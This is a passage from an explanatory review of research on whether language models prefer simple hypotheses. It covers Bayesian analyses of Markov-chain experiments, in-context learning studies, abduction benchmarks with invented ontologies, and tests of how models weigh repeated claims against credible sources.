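Deora and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule. If both classes have the same prior, the posterior odds depend on how probable each class makes the sequence, averaged over all the chains in the class. That average includes the many chains that fit badly. For a sequence X of T symbols, its logarithm is approximately

ln p(X | order s) ≈ best fit − (number of free parameters ÷ 2) × ln T

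The "best fit" is the log-probability of the sequence under the chain of order s that makes it most probable. The second term arises because we average over all possible parameter values instead of using only the best ones. With T observations, we can estimate a parameter to within roughly 1/√T, so only about that fraction of its possible values predict the sequence well. Averaging therefore multiplies the best-fit probability by about 1/√T for each parameter, which subtracts ½ ln T per parameter from the log-probability.

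With three symbols, a chain of order s has 3^s possible contexts. Each context needs three probabilities, but they must add up to 1, so only two are free. For a sequence of 200 symbols, the length used in the test with second-order chains, this gives:

| Order of the chain | Contexts | Free parameters | Approximate penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 143.1 |

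A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The penalty for the second-order class is 6 × ln 200, or about 32 nats, larger than the penalty for the first-order class. For the second-order class to be preferred, its best chain must make the sequence at least 200^6 (64 trillion) times as probable as the best first-order chain does.

If the sequence comes from a first-order chain, the second-order class can improve the fit only by matching chance fluctuations. This improves the fit by about half a nat per extra parameter on average, or 6 nats for the 12 extra parameters. If the sequence comes from a second-order chain, the improvement grows in proportion to the sequence's length, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length. For example, if the extra symbol of context improves the fit by 0.3 nats per symbol, the two classes score equally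 at about 90 symbols, and the second-order class scores better on longer sequences.

The formula overstates the penalty at this length because it omits terms that don't grow with T. When the three symbols follow one another equally often, an exact average over all chains gives a penalty of about 11 nats instead of 32. After subtracting the 6 nats that the complex class gains from chance fluctuations, the simple class is ahead by about 5 nats, or odds of roughly 100 to 1. An ideal reasoner would still choose the simple class, but with much less confidence than the formula implies.

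### The training mixture as a prior

These calculations give the two classes equal priors because the model was trained on equal numbers of sequences from each. If a tenth of the training sequences were first-order, the prior odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of the complex class, a log-odds advantage of ln 9, or 2.2 nats. That is less than the simple class's lead, so an ideal reasoner would still use first-order counts on first-order sequences.

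Deora and colleagues varied the share of first-order sequences from 10% to 90%, with third-order sequences making up the rest. Even when the share of first-order sequences was low, the models learned to use first-order counts on them, as the calculation predicts. But when the share was very high, the models had trouble with third-order sequences and tended to use first-order counts on those too.

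A Bayesian prior does not explain this second result well. When 90% of the training sequences are simple, the prior would put the complex class only 2.2 nats behind, and a long third-order sequence easily provides enough evidence to overcome that. More likely, the models had seen too few third-order sequences to learn how to count three-symbol contexts. Doubling the number of sequences per training step from 32 to 64 helped, even though the proportions stayed the same. The training mixture therefore sets the prior odds between patterns and also determines whether the model learns to recognise a pattern at all. The simple pattern took fewer examples to learn, which resembles the bias toward simple functions that Mingard and colleagues found in networks' weights.

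When the researchers removed simple sequences from training, the preference for simplicity disappeared. Models trained only on third-order chains used third-order counts even on first-order sequences, and the regression models behaved the same way. Bayes' rule also predicts this, since a class with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero however well it fits the data. If the models had a general preference for simple explanations, it should have remained after the change in training.

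Models also had difficulty with classes that were absent from their training. When a model trained on first-order and third-order chains received second-order sequences, it did not rely on first-order counts, but it did not clearly use either second-order or third-order counts instead. The simplest adequate hypothesis was second-order, but the model's training had never required it to use one.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how much a learned prior improves prediction. They trained one transformer on sequences from coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. They then tested both on the 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower, close to the 2.290-bit difference between ideal Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors.

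They also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. Each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of numbers that changed independently, and a model learned to exploit this independence. The researchers then scrambled the tokens so that the two numbers were no longer independent. After 1,024 tokens, the model's loss was still 2.309 bits per token higher than that of a predictor using the true probabilities. For an ideal Bayesian predictor with the same training assumptions, the gap was 2.299 bits. Longer sequences would not have helped much, because neither predictor allowed for any dependence between the numbers.

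### Frequency can produce a preference for simplicity

The razor in these experiments is compatible with frequency matching. In the earlier example, a rigid hypothesis allows 4 outcomes and a flexible one allows 64, including those 4. If a training corpus contains 6,400 cases of each, each of the 4 shared outcomes appears 1,600 times because of the rigid hypothesis and 100 times because of the flexible one. A model that merely learned these proportions would favour the rigid hypothesis 16 to 1 when given one of those outcomes, without needing a separate preference for simplicity.

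The same reasoning applies to the Markov chains. A complex class divides its share of the training data among many more patterns, so most sequences that look first-order came from first-order chains. Simplicity affects the model's choice through the frequencies in the training data.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity if the most likely hypotheses get the shortest codes. Deora and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining the simpler class in advance as the one with fewer free parameters.

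To test this kind of simplicity against frequency, an experimenter would have to make complex patterns far more common than simple ones. With second-order chains and 200 symbols, the simple class leads by 5 nats on first-order data, so the complex class would have to be more than 100 times as common before an ideal reasoner chose it. Deora and colleagues varied how common each class was, but their most uneven mixture was 9 to 1, which is not enough to reverse the ideal choice.

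These experiments also deal with how often a type of pattern occurs, whereas the worry that a model will repeat a popular theory is about how often a particular claim occurs. In ordinary text, a complex explanation of a particular event can be the most common one for that event, even if simple explanations are more common overall.

### When the same patterns recur

Deora and colleagues generated a new chain for every training sequence, but the same topics recur in ordinary text. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training patterns recur. In one of their tasks, each sequence records the colours of balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns. A model can learn the general method of counting the colours in the current sequence, or it can memorise the urns and work out which one the balls came from. Memorising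 gives better predictions on the training urns but fails on new ones.

The models often learned the general method first and switched to memorising later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch with a formula:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much memorising lowers the loss, and ΔC is the extra complexity of storing all the urns. The constants α and γ, and a third inside ΔC, describe how the network learns. Early in training, the extra complexity outweighs the lower loss, so the model uses the simpler general method. As N grows, the lower loss comes to outweigh the complexity, and the model switches to memorising. Adding urns delays this switch. The formula closely predicted the models' outputs across many training runs and three kinds of task, but the researchers fitted the constants to those outputs and estimated complexity with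 file-compression programs.

A model can thus begin with a simple method that works on new cases and end up assuming that a new case is one of the familiar ones. Wider networks made this switch more readily, as if they penalised complexity less. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) models the urn task mathematically, without needing to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, and also finds that the general solution appears first because it is simpler. These results come from networks that repeatedly see a limited set of patterns, so we can't tell from them how far along this process a large commercial model would be.

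### Paying for a hypothesis while learning it

The usual training loss leaves out the bits needed to describe the network, as noted earlier. But Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that it does charge for the hypothesis that a model forms while reading a prompt. Their argument relies on prequential coding, in which a sender encodes each item using a predictor that has learned from all the previous items:

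total bits = Σ −log₂ p(next item | all previous items)

The receiver can decode the first item, update a predictor identical to the sender's, decode the second item, and so on. The sender therefore never has to transmit the hypothesis separately. When a language model predicts each token in a sequence from the ones before it, its loss is exactly this sum.

Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in a row. A simple learner assumes a single probability of heads and estimates it as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). A more complex learner allows odd-numbered and even-numbered tosses to have different probabilities, so it keeps two separate counts. Their costs in bits are:

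| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One count | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 3.17 |
| Two counts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4.64 |

Both learners come to predict heads, but the complex one needs about 1.5 more bits because it has to learn the same thing twice. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats this kind of excess as a penalty on complexity, equal to the prequential total minus the bits needed to encode the data if the final predictor had been used from the start. Here a predictor that was certain of heads would have needed no bits, so the penalty is the entire total in each row.

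This argument leaves room for frequency to matter, because the sum does not include the bits needed to describe the learner itself. Elmoznino and colleagues respond that a learner trained on many different tasks can't simply memorise one of them. But it can still be better prepared for the common ones. If complicated patterns are common in training, a model can learn to recognise them after a few examples, which gives them short codes. Minimising loss therefore favours hypotheses that this particular learner picks up quickly, which need not be those with the shortest programs.

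To test their account, the researchers trained two versions of the same network. One was trained to predict outputs for new inputs, as in ordinary in-context learning, and the other to predict outputs for inputs already in the prompt, which rewarded fit alone. With short prompts, the first version predicted new cases better in all three tasks they compared. Given 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, the second version fitted curves that were too complicated. With long prompts, the two versions did about equally well, because overfitting is less likely with more data.

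In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) apply the same accounting to the training of image classifiers. When data are scarce, a simple but unreliable clue, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, gives the shortest total code. The digit's shape takes more bits to learn, so using it shortens the total only when there are more data. When the researchers trained networks on different amounts of data, the networks switched clues in the order the code lengths predicted. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data can therefore rely on a misleading clue.

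### Where in-context learning falls short

Lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model finds a good hypothesis. Elmoznino and colleagues used a version of the game Mastermind, in which the model has to infer a hidden eight-digit code. Each example gives a guess, the number of digits with the right value in the right place, and the number with the right value in any place. Given many examples, a network trained on them predicted the scores of new guesses better than a model that learned from them in context. The in-context learner was underfitting, perhaps because it had to process all the examples in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

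Performance also depended on the model's architecture. A standard transformer did well on Mastermind, but models with other designs did not. State-space models, which process a sequence by updating a running summary, did better than the standard transformer on sequences meant to imitate some statistical properties of language.

GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind than small networks trained on the game, and even worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted each score from how often it had appeared in the prompt. Broad pretraining had not given GPT-4 suitable hypotheses for this task, or at least GPT-4 couldn't use them without writing out its reasoning.

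Some such tasks are still hard for newer models. *CL-bench* (2026) includes problems in which a model must discover laws from data in its prompt. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those with experimental data and 16.8% of those with observational data. These problems are much richer than Mastermind, so the scores can't show how much models have improved since GPT-4.

Training on artificial data can help a model with unfamiliar material. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on such data and then given Wikipedia text in six languages, with no change to its weights. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes, depending on the language. A broad enough prior can evidently cover patterns that never appeared in training, though the model needed a very long prompt to find them.

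### GPT-4 and later models

Deora and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4, by then an older model, followed Occam's razor. Each of their 50 prompts listed labelled strings of five to seven binary digits. Under the simple rule, the label was the first digit, and under the complex rule, it was the majority value of three other digits. For 10110, the simple rule gives 1, while a complex rule using the second, fourth and fifth digits gives 0. When both rules fitted all the examples, GPT-4 usually followed the simple one on a final string where they disagreed.

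This is weaker evidence than the results from small networks, because nobody controlled GPT-4's training mixture. Text and code probably contain many more cases of copying the first item than of taking the majority of three particular digits. The simple rule was probably also the more common one, so a preference for either simple or common rules could explain the result.

The researchers also used prompts meant to fit only the complex (majority) rule, and GPT-4's answers then agreed more with that rule. But they chose examples on which the two rules disagreed, and because there are only two possible labels, every label was the opposite of the first digit. "Reverse the first digit" therefore fitted the examples too and gave the same final answer as the majority rule, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4 learned to take a majority.

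In *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, Wang (2025) tested Qwen2 and Gemma 2, two families of open models from 2024. Each prompt used the invented word "bnik" for a numerical concept, such as "less than half", and gave ten positive and ten negative examples. Wang measured a concept's complexity by the number of operations in its shortest definition. In the largest Qwen2 model, accuracy fell from 90% at the simplest level to 74% at the most complex. In a smaller Gemma 2 model, it fell from 83% to 66%. Simple concepts were therefore easier to learn, but the results don't show which concept a model would choose if two fitted the examples equally well.

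Wang also found that another open model, K2-65B, generally learned "more than" a given proportion better than "less than" the same proportion. This measure of complexity cannot explain the difference, because both definitions have the same length. People show a similar difference, and some researchers think this is because people understand "less than" as a hidden negation. "More than" is also more common in English, so familiarity might explain the difference instead, but Wang did not test this.

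*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked more recent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for many different hypotheses that fit the same observations, such as logical formulas relating two parents' traits to their offspring's. A program listed every valid answer in advance. The models often gave valid answers, but they repeated a small part of the list, especially when the list was long.

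Asking a model repeatedly does little to correct this. If a valid hypothesis has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each attempt, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Models with stronger reasoning generally found more of the valid hypotheses but still missed many. The benchmark measures how many of the valid hypotheses a model finds, not whether it favours simple or familiar ones.

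## Proposing explanations in invented worlds

When a network continues a pattern, researchers can only infer its hypothesis from its predictions. A model that explains an event in words has to state its assumptions, so researchers can count them. But if the event is familiar, the model may simply repeat an explanation from its training data.

### Counting the steps in everyday explanations

*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations written by GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all long out of date. Each question offered two possible causes or effects of an everyday event. For example, a balloon might have expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it. The model wrote an explanation for each option as a chain of if–then steps. A scoring method, IBE-Eval, then picked the option with the better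 explanation.

The method used four criteria. An explanation was consistent if a logic solver could use its steps to get from the premise to the conclusion. Parsimony was measured by proof depth, which is the number of steps the solver needed, and by concept drift, which is the number of nouns in the explanation that were not in the premise or conclusion. An explanation of the balloon that added "air" and "pressure" would have a drift of 2. Coherence measured how strongly each "if" supported its "then", and uncertainty measured hedging with words such as "might".

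The table shows how often choosing by each criterion gave the correct option across the three models and two sets of questions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Criterion | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 53% | 55% |
| Parsimony (proof depth) | 53% | 60% | 67% |
| Parsimony (concept drift) | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Coherence | 56% | 60% | 66% |
| Uncertainty | 56% | 62% | 70% |
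| All criteria combined | 70% | 73% | 77% |

Consistency hardly helped to identify the right option, because the models could write a valid argument for almost anything. Parsimony was a better guide, but still a weak one. Explanations of the wrong option had, on average, 6% more steps and 10% more new concepts. The depth measure was also flawed, because it was set to zero when the solver found no proof, which made broken explanations look like the simplest possible.

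Familiarity could explain why the correct options had shorter explanations. Many texts mention people blowing up balloons, so a model can connect blowing into a balloon with the balloon expanding in a couple of steps. But it has to make up a story in which pricking a balloon makes it expand, which probably takes more steps and nouns. Everyday questions can't separate this effect from a preference for simplicity.

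### A world with missing statements

*Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) avoids the problem by using invented categories. Its benchmark, InAbHyD, tests induction (inferring a general rule from cases) and abduction (inferring a fact that would explain an observation).

A program builds each problem from an ontology tree, in which every category except the lowest ones branches into two or three narrower categories. The height of the tree controls the difficulty. Categories have made-up names, such as "dalpist", while people and properties have ordinary ones. The program then writes axioms, which are statements about this world. Each axiom places a person in a category ("Amy is a rompus"), places one category inside another ("rompuses are dalpists"), or gives a category a property ("dalpists are liquid").

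Next, the program hides some of the axioms and generates about three observations that point to each hidden one. The model receives the remaining axioms and the observations in plain English, and must propose hypotheses that explain the observations.

In one easy problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The hidden axiom, "dalpists are rainy", explains all three observations. A model could also explain them by proposing that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy, but this requires three assumptions instead of one.

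Ordinary text contains no claims about whether dalpists are rainy, so the benchmark can compare a simple hypothesis with a complex one without either being more common. If a model chooses the complex one, we can't explain that choice by how common the hypothesis is.

### Weak accuracy, strong accuracy and quality

An answer is weakly correct if its hypotheses explain all the observations, and strongly correct if they exactly match the hidden axioms. A third measure, quality, gives partial credit for parsimony. For an answer that explains everything, it is

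q(H) = [ (1 ÷ |H|) × Σ n(h) ] ÷ [ (1 ÷ |H*|) × Σ n(h*) ]

H is the model's set of hypotheses, H* is the set of hidden axioms, and |H| and |H*| are the number of statements in each. n(h) is the number of times h is used as a premise in proofs of the observations. The formula compares the average n(h) for the model's hypotheses with the average for the hidden axioms. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

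Sun and Saparov illustrate this with real animals. There are nine observations: Fae is strong, not slow and warm-blooded; Sam, Alice and Bob are hairy; and Jack, Noah and Oliver are mammals. The three hidden axioms are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each helps explain three observations. Now suppose a model proposes five hypotheses instead:

| Hypothesis | Times used |
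|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rats are mammals | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | 1 |

The total is 10, an average of 2 per hypothesis. The hidden axioms average 3, so the quality is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The answer loses marks for treating rats and squirrels separately, although both are rodents, and for adding a rule about cats that the rule about mammals already covers. Without the rule about cats, the quality would be 0.75.

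A model could also repeat the nine observations as nine hypotheses. This answer would be weakly correct, since every statement implies itself, but its quality would be only 0.33. High weak accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has explained anything.

Strong accuracy requires the right level of generality as well as the smallest number of hypotheses. In another problem, three people are moderate, and all three are gergits, which are one kind of dalpist. "Gergits are moderate" and "dalpists are moderate" each explain the three observations with one statement, so they have the same quality. But only the first matches the hidden axiom. It is also the better guess if the three people are a random sample of dalpists. Three of the eight dalpists in the problem are gergits, so three dalpists chosen at random would all be gergits only once in 56 times. However, the problem includes no information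 about how the program chose the people.

### Results by height

Sun and Saparov tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B, on 100 problems in each setting. At this sample size, the margin of error can reach 10 percentage points.

When only one axiom was missing and the tree was shallow, the models did well. In taller trees, their accuracy depended on which kind of axiom was missing. At height 4, Gemma's weak accuracy was nearly 50% when it had to infer which category a person belonged to, but only around 10% when it had to infer that one category was part of another. Inferring a person's category is easier because a model can often search for a category with the right property and ignore the rest of the tree.

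Problems with several missing axioms were much harder. Between height 1 and height 2, the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of missing axioms rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. If a model solved 80% of problems with three missing axioms and found each axiom independently, it would solve about 77% of problems averaging 3.5. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from the more complicated tree and the way the hypotheses interact, as Sun and Saparov suggest.

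One height-1 problem has 8 visible axioms, 9 observations and 3 hidden axioms. A height-4 problem has 48 visible axioms, 24 observations and 8 hidden axioms. At height 4, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of problems, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. Quality was low partly because incomplete answers score zero. With a weak accuracy of 20%, average quality could not exceed about 0.2 even if every complete answer were as good as the hidden axioms. But quality was notably lower than weak accuracy, so many of the complete answers were also wasteful.

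Sun and Saparov also tested two OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and o3. Both did better than Llama 3 70B on all three measures. In shallow trees, weak accuracy was often close to perfect, meaning the models could usually explain all the observations. They found the best explanation less often, as strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

### Examples and prompts

In another test, each prompt included eight worked examples with the correct hypotheses and a proof of every observation. When the examples came from trees as tall as the one in the test problem, strong accuracy and quality improved at heights 3 and 4. Examples with a single hypothesis in a tree of height 1 made no significant difference, even though they too showed one general rule replacing several statements. This suggests that the models needed help working through a tall tree more than a hint that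 shorter answers were better.

The researchers also compared two prompting methods on Llama 3 70B, GPT-5.4 and o3. Chain-of-thought prompting tells a model to reason step by step, while buffer-of-thought prompting also gives it a reusable outline to follow. Buffer-of-thought prompting generally produced higher scores, but the gains were mostly in weak accuracy.

### How the answers go wrong

Sun and Saparov read 200 responses to find recurring mistakes. They then had GPT-4o assign one type of error to each mistaken response in the full set. The most common type at every height was an unnecessary hypothesis. GPT-4o made such mistakes itself, so its count may not be exact.

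For example, in one problem, David and Brian are sorples, sorples are dropants, and dropants are gompers. Angela is a gomper, and all three people are rainy. A model proposed both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy". The first explains all three cases and implies the second. If these were the model's only hypotheses, its answer would score 0.83.

Other models gave an observation as its own explanation. In one problem, Shirley, Emma and Christopher are borpins because every gwompant is a borpin. To apply this rule to Shirley, a model has to work out that Shirley is a rorpant, that rorpants are dolpers and that dolpers are gwompants. One model instead wrote "Shirley is a borpin", which is true but doesn't help explain why Emma and Christopher are borpins. An answer made entirely of such statements would resemble Ahuja and colleagues' flat grammar, which listed every type of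 sentence in the data.

Restating the evidence is also the safest answer, because the observations are already known to be true. "All rodents are mammals" implies the two narrower rules about rats and squirrels, so it can't be more probable than they are, as with Popper's straight lines and parabolas. A cautious model might therefore give several narrow hypotheses because together they claim less than the general rule. To argue that the general rule is more probable, we would have to compare it with a hypothesis that contradicts it, such as "rats and squirrels are mammals, but other rodents are not".

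The other two types of error have little to do with simplicity. Some models reversed a rule, for instance by writing "all mammals are cats" when the hidden axiom was "all cats are mammals". Others used categories or people that were not in the problem, often because they had appeared in the worked examples.

### Preferring a simple answer and finding one

A model can miss the simplest explanation because it doesn't prefer simple explanations, or because it prefers them but fails to find the simplest one. The title of Sun and Saparov's paper suggests the first, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

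In the prompts they print, the researchers tell the model to "produce hypotheses to explain all observations", but do not ask for the simplest hypotheses or the fewest. A separate system prompt, which they describe but do not print in full, specifies the output format. A model that adds a redundant rule has therefore still followed the printed instructions, and may have added the rule to be thorough. The results show what models do by default, but not how well they would do if asked for the shortest explanation.

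The errors point to both causes. The model that wrote "every gomper is rainy" had found the simplest explanation and then added to it, so a failure to search can't explain its error. But a model that gives separate rules for rats and squirrels may never have found the one rule about rodents that would cover both.

Low weak accuracy is better evidence of a failure to find an answer. Gemma could have scored 100% by copying out the observations, but it scored only about 10% on the hardest type of problem with one missing axiom. Its wrong answers were apparently failed attempts at a more general explanation. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for simplicity, since explaining observations normally means doing more than repeating them.

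Changing the instructions would help separate the two causes. If a model gave much shorter answers when asked for the fewest hypotheses, it must have been able to find them all along. If the gap remained, the search would be the more likely problem. Researchers could also show a model the five hypotheses about animals alongside the three hidden axioms, and ask which set explains the observations better. A model that picked the three but wrote five itself would favour the simpler set but be unable to produce it. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two sets would be less reliable, because shorter text tends to be more probable anyway.

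Researchers already treat choosing and producing explanations as different tasks. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of such work, separates generating hypotheses from evaluating them. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same material. In a set of short everyday stories, Qwen-3.5-27B chose the right explanation 92.0% of the time when it reasoned step by step. When it wrote its own explanations, a judging model accepted 52.7% of them. The two figures are not directly comparable, since guessing can raise the score only in the first task and the judge may reject a good explanation that differs from the reference answer. Salimi and colleagues also did not measure simplicity, so we can't assume that models recognise simple explanations as easily as plausible ones. Older models were poor even at choosing. When Dalal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which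 of two explanations was more plausible, it was right only 54% of the time on average.

### Measuring the distance from the minimum

Each problem in *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) has several worlds of 9 to 12 objects and a general rule that some objects break. The model writes one formula that picks out the exceptions in all the worlds, and a solver calculates how few exceptions an explanation needs. Suppose the rule is that birds fly, and three of the ten birds in a world do not. A formula that marks all ten as exceptions is valid, because no remaining bird breaks the rule, but it marks seven more than necessary.

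Batzoglou tested eleven models on 600 problems. Even the strongest models that usually gave valid formulas, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, marked about 1 to 1.5 more exceptions per world than the solver's minimum. The true excess may be smaller, because the solver could choose exceptions separately in each world, while the models had to cover every world with one formula.

GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its formulas were very long and it gave fewer valid answers than the leading group. In such small worlds, a long formula can often reach the minimum by handling exceptions case by case. GPT-5.4's answers were therefore simple by number of exceptions but not by description length. Many of its formulas also failed when Batzoglou applied them to new worlds, as we would expect if they overfitted the original cases.

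## Repeated claims against credible sources

When a chatbot searches the web, it may retrieve five pages that make the same claim and one that contradicts it. Several groups have tested whether models favour the claim that appears on more pages or the one from better sources.

### Why a copy is not new evidence

Suppose a town archive gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and an anonymous blog gives 1934. The archive's claim favours 1931 by 4 to 1, and the blog's claim favours 1934 by 2.5 to 1. If both years were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6 to 1, for 1931, which is a probability of about 62%.

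A second blog then copies the first. The copy would give 1934 whichever year is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1.6 to 1 for 1931. A reader who mistakes the copy for an independent report double counts the first blog's evidence, multiplying 2.5 by 2.5 to get 6.25 to 1 for 1934. This outweighs the archive, and the probability of 1931 falls to 39%.

A shared origin is often also the simplest explanation of identical texts. Suppose two independent writers produce the same sentence once in 1,000 cases, while copying always produces it. Even if only one pair of pages in ten shares an origin, the odds that two identical pages do are about 111 to 1. The number of pages that agree should therefore count for less when their wording matches more exactly.

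### Two tables from two sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose the correct value. Because the entities were invented, the models could not have learned the answer in training, and the two values were about equally plausible. The researchers also invented the sources, so the results concern types of source rather than the reputation of a particular newspaper.

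Many models tend to favour a table because of its position, so the researchers presented all 7,440 conflicts in both orders. They measured source preference as a difference between two probabilities:

source preference = P(A | sources given) − P(A | no sources given)

P(A) is the probability a model gives to the value in table A, divided by the total probability it gives to the two answers. For example, if P(A) is 50% without sources and 62% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a newspaper, the model's preference for the government agency is 12 percentage points.

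Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers replaced the circulation figure with an equally large article number, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just responding to big numbers.

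Models did not always express these preferences when asked directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, their direct answers showed a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 they showed a significant preference in the opposite direction.

### Repeating one user or adding another

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users, the most and least preferred types. They strengthened the users' side in three ways:

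| Condition | What the prompt contained on the users' side | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One user's table, printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Majority in two tables | The same table printed twice, under two different users | 33.9 points |
| Majority in one table | One table, with two users in its heading | 6.2 points |

All 13 models favoured the social media side whenever the table appeared twice. When it appeared only once, the models still favoured the government, even though two users disagreed with the government. The figures are changes in preference, so a model that began with a 10-point preference for the government and moved 30 points towards the user would end up favouring the user by 20.

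Printing one user's table again had about five times the effect of adding a second user's name to the heading. A careful reader would usually give the second user more weight, because a repeated table adds no evidence, while a second user may have checked the fact separately. The prompts did not state whether the two users had worked independently, so we can't tell how much weight the second one deserved. Repetition also made the models more likely to favour tables with no source, and most models then chose these over a single table with a source.

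The models had to pick an answer without writing out any reasoning. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, instead let models reject a claim. They showed each model news reports from invented outlets and asked whether a claim about an invented person was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source |
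|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

The models had no way to recognise these claims as false and accepted true ones at nearly the same rates, so the useful comparison is between columns. Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and found that printing one user's table twice was enough to make the model favour it. Here, repeating a claim raised acceptance only when the copies came from different outlets. The effect of repetition therefore depends on the task, and may be greater when a model has to choose between two answers.

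With ten copies, acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, so the two smaller models did not simply multiply the odds with each copy either. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the claims when the three reports were worded differently, but 76% when they were identical. Treating identical wording as a sign of copying would explain this difference, though different wording does not prove that reports are independent.

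Models also have no earlier beliefs about invented facts. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that twelve models adopted a suggested answer more readily if they had already given it a higher probability. Bayes' rule predicts some effect of this kind, but the effect means that a claim common in both the training text and the retrieved pages may benefit from its frequency twice.

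### Reducing the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues first changed the prompt to tell models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This reduced the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, to give the same answers with and without repetition. An unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, received each prompt with no table repeated. The model in training, the student, received both that prompt and a version with one table repeated. Training minimised

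loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answer probabilities. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, the training had these effects:

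| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

Repetition bias fell the most, by 79.2%, when the other table had no source. This model's initial preference for the government over social media was only 3.4 points, so even a modest effect of repetition could have reversed it.

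The researchers tested this method on only one model and acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked in their simple setting. After training, the model responded more similarly to two users with separate tables and to two users sharing one table. That is an improvement if one user copied the other, but if both checked the fact themselves, the model may now give their agreement too little weight.

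### The same words in one record or four

A claim can gain weight even when no sentence is repeated. Retrieval systems cut web pages into records before passing them to a model, so one page can fill several records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, took four 40-word passages from a single document and gave them to four small open models as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. They then compared the probability of the answer that the passages supported with that of the opposite answer.

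Splitting the document into four records raised this probability by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Merging passages from four separate documents into one record lowered it by 9.1 to 31.8 points. The models apparently responded to the number of records, whether or not each had a separate origin.

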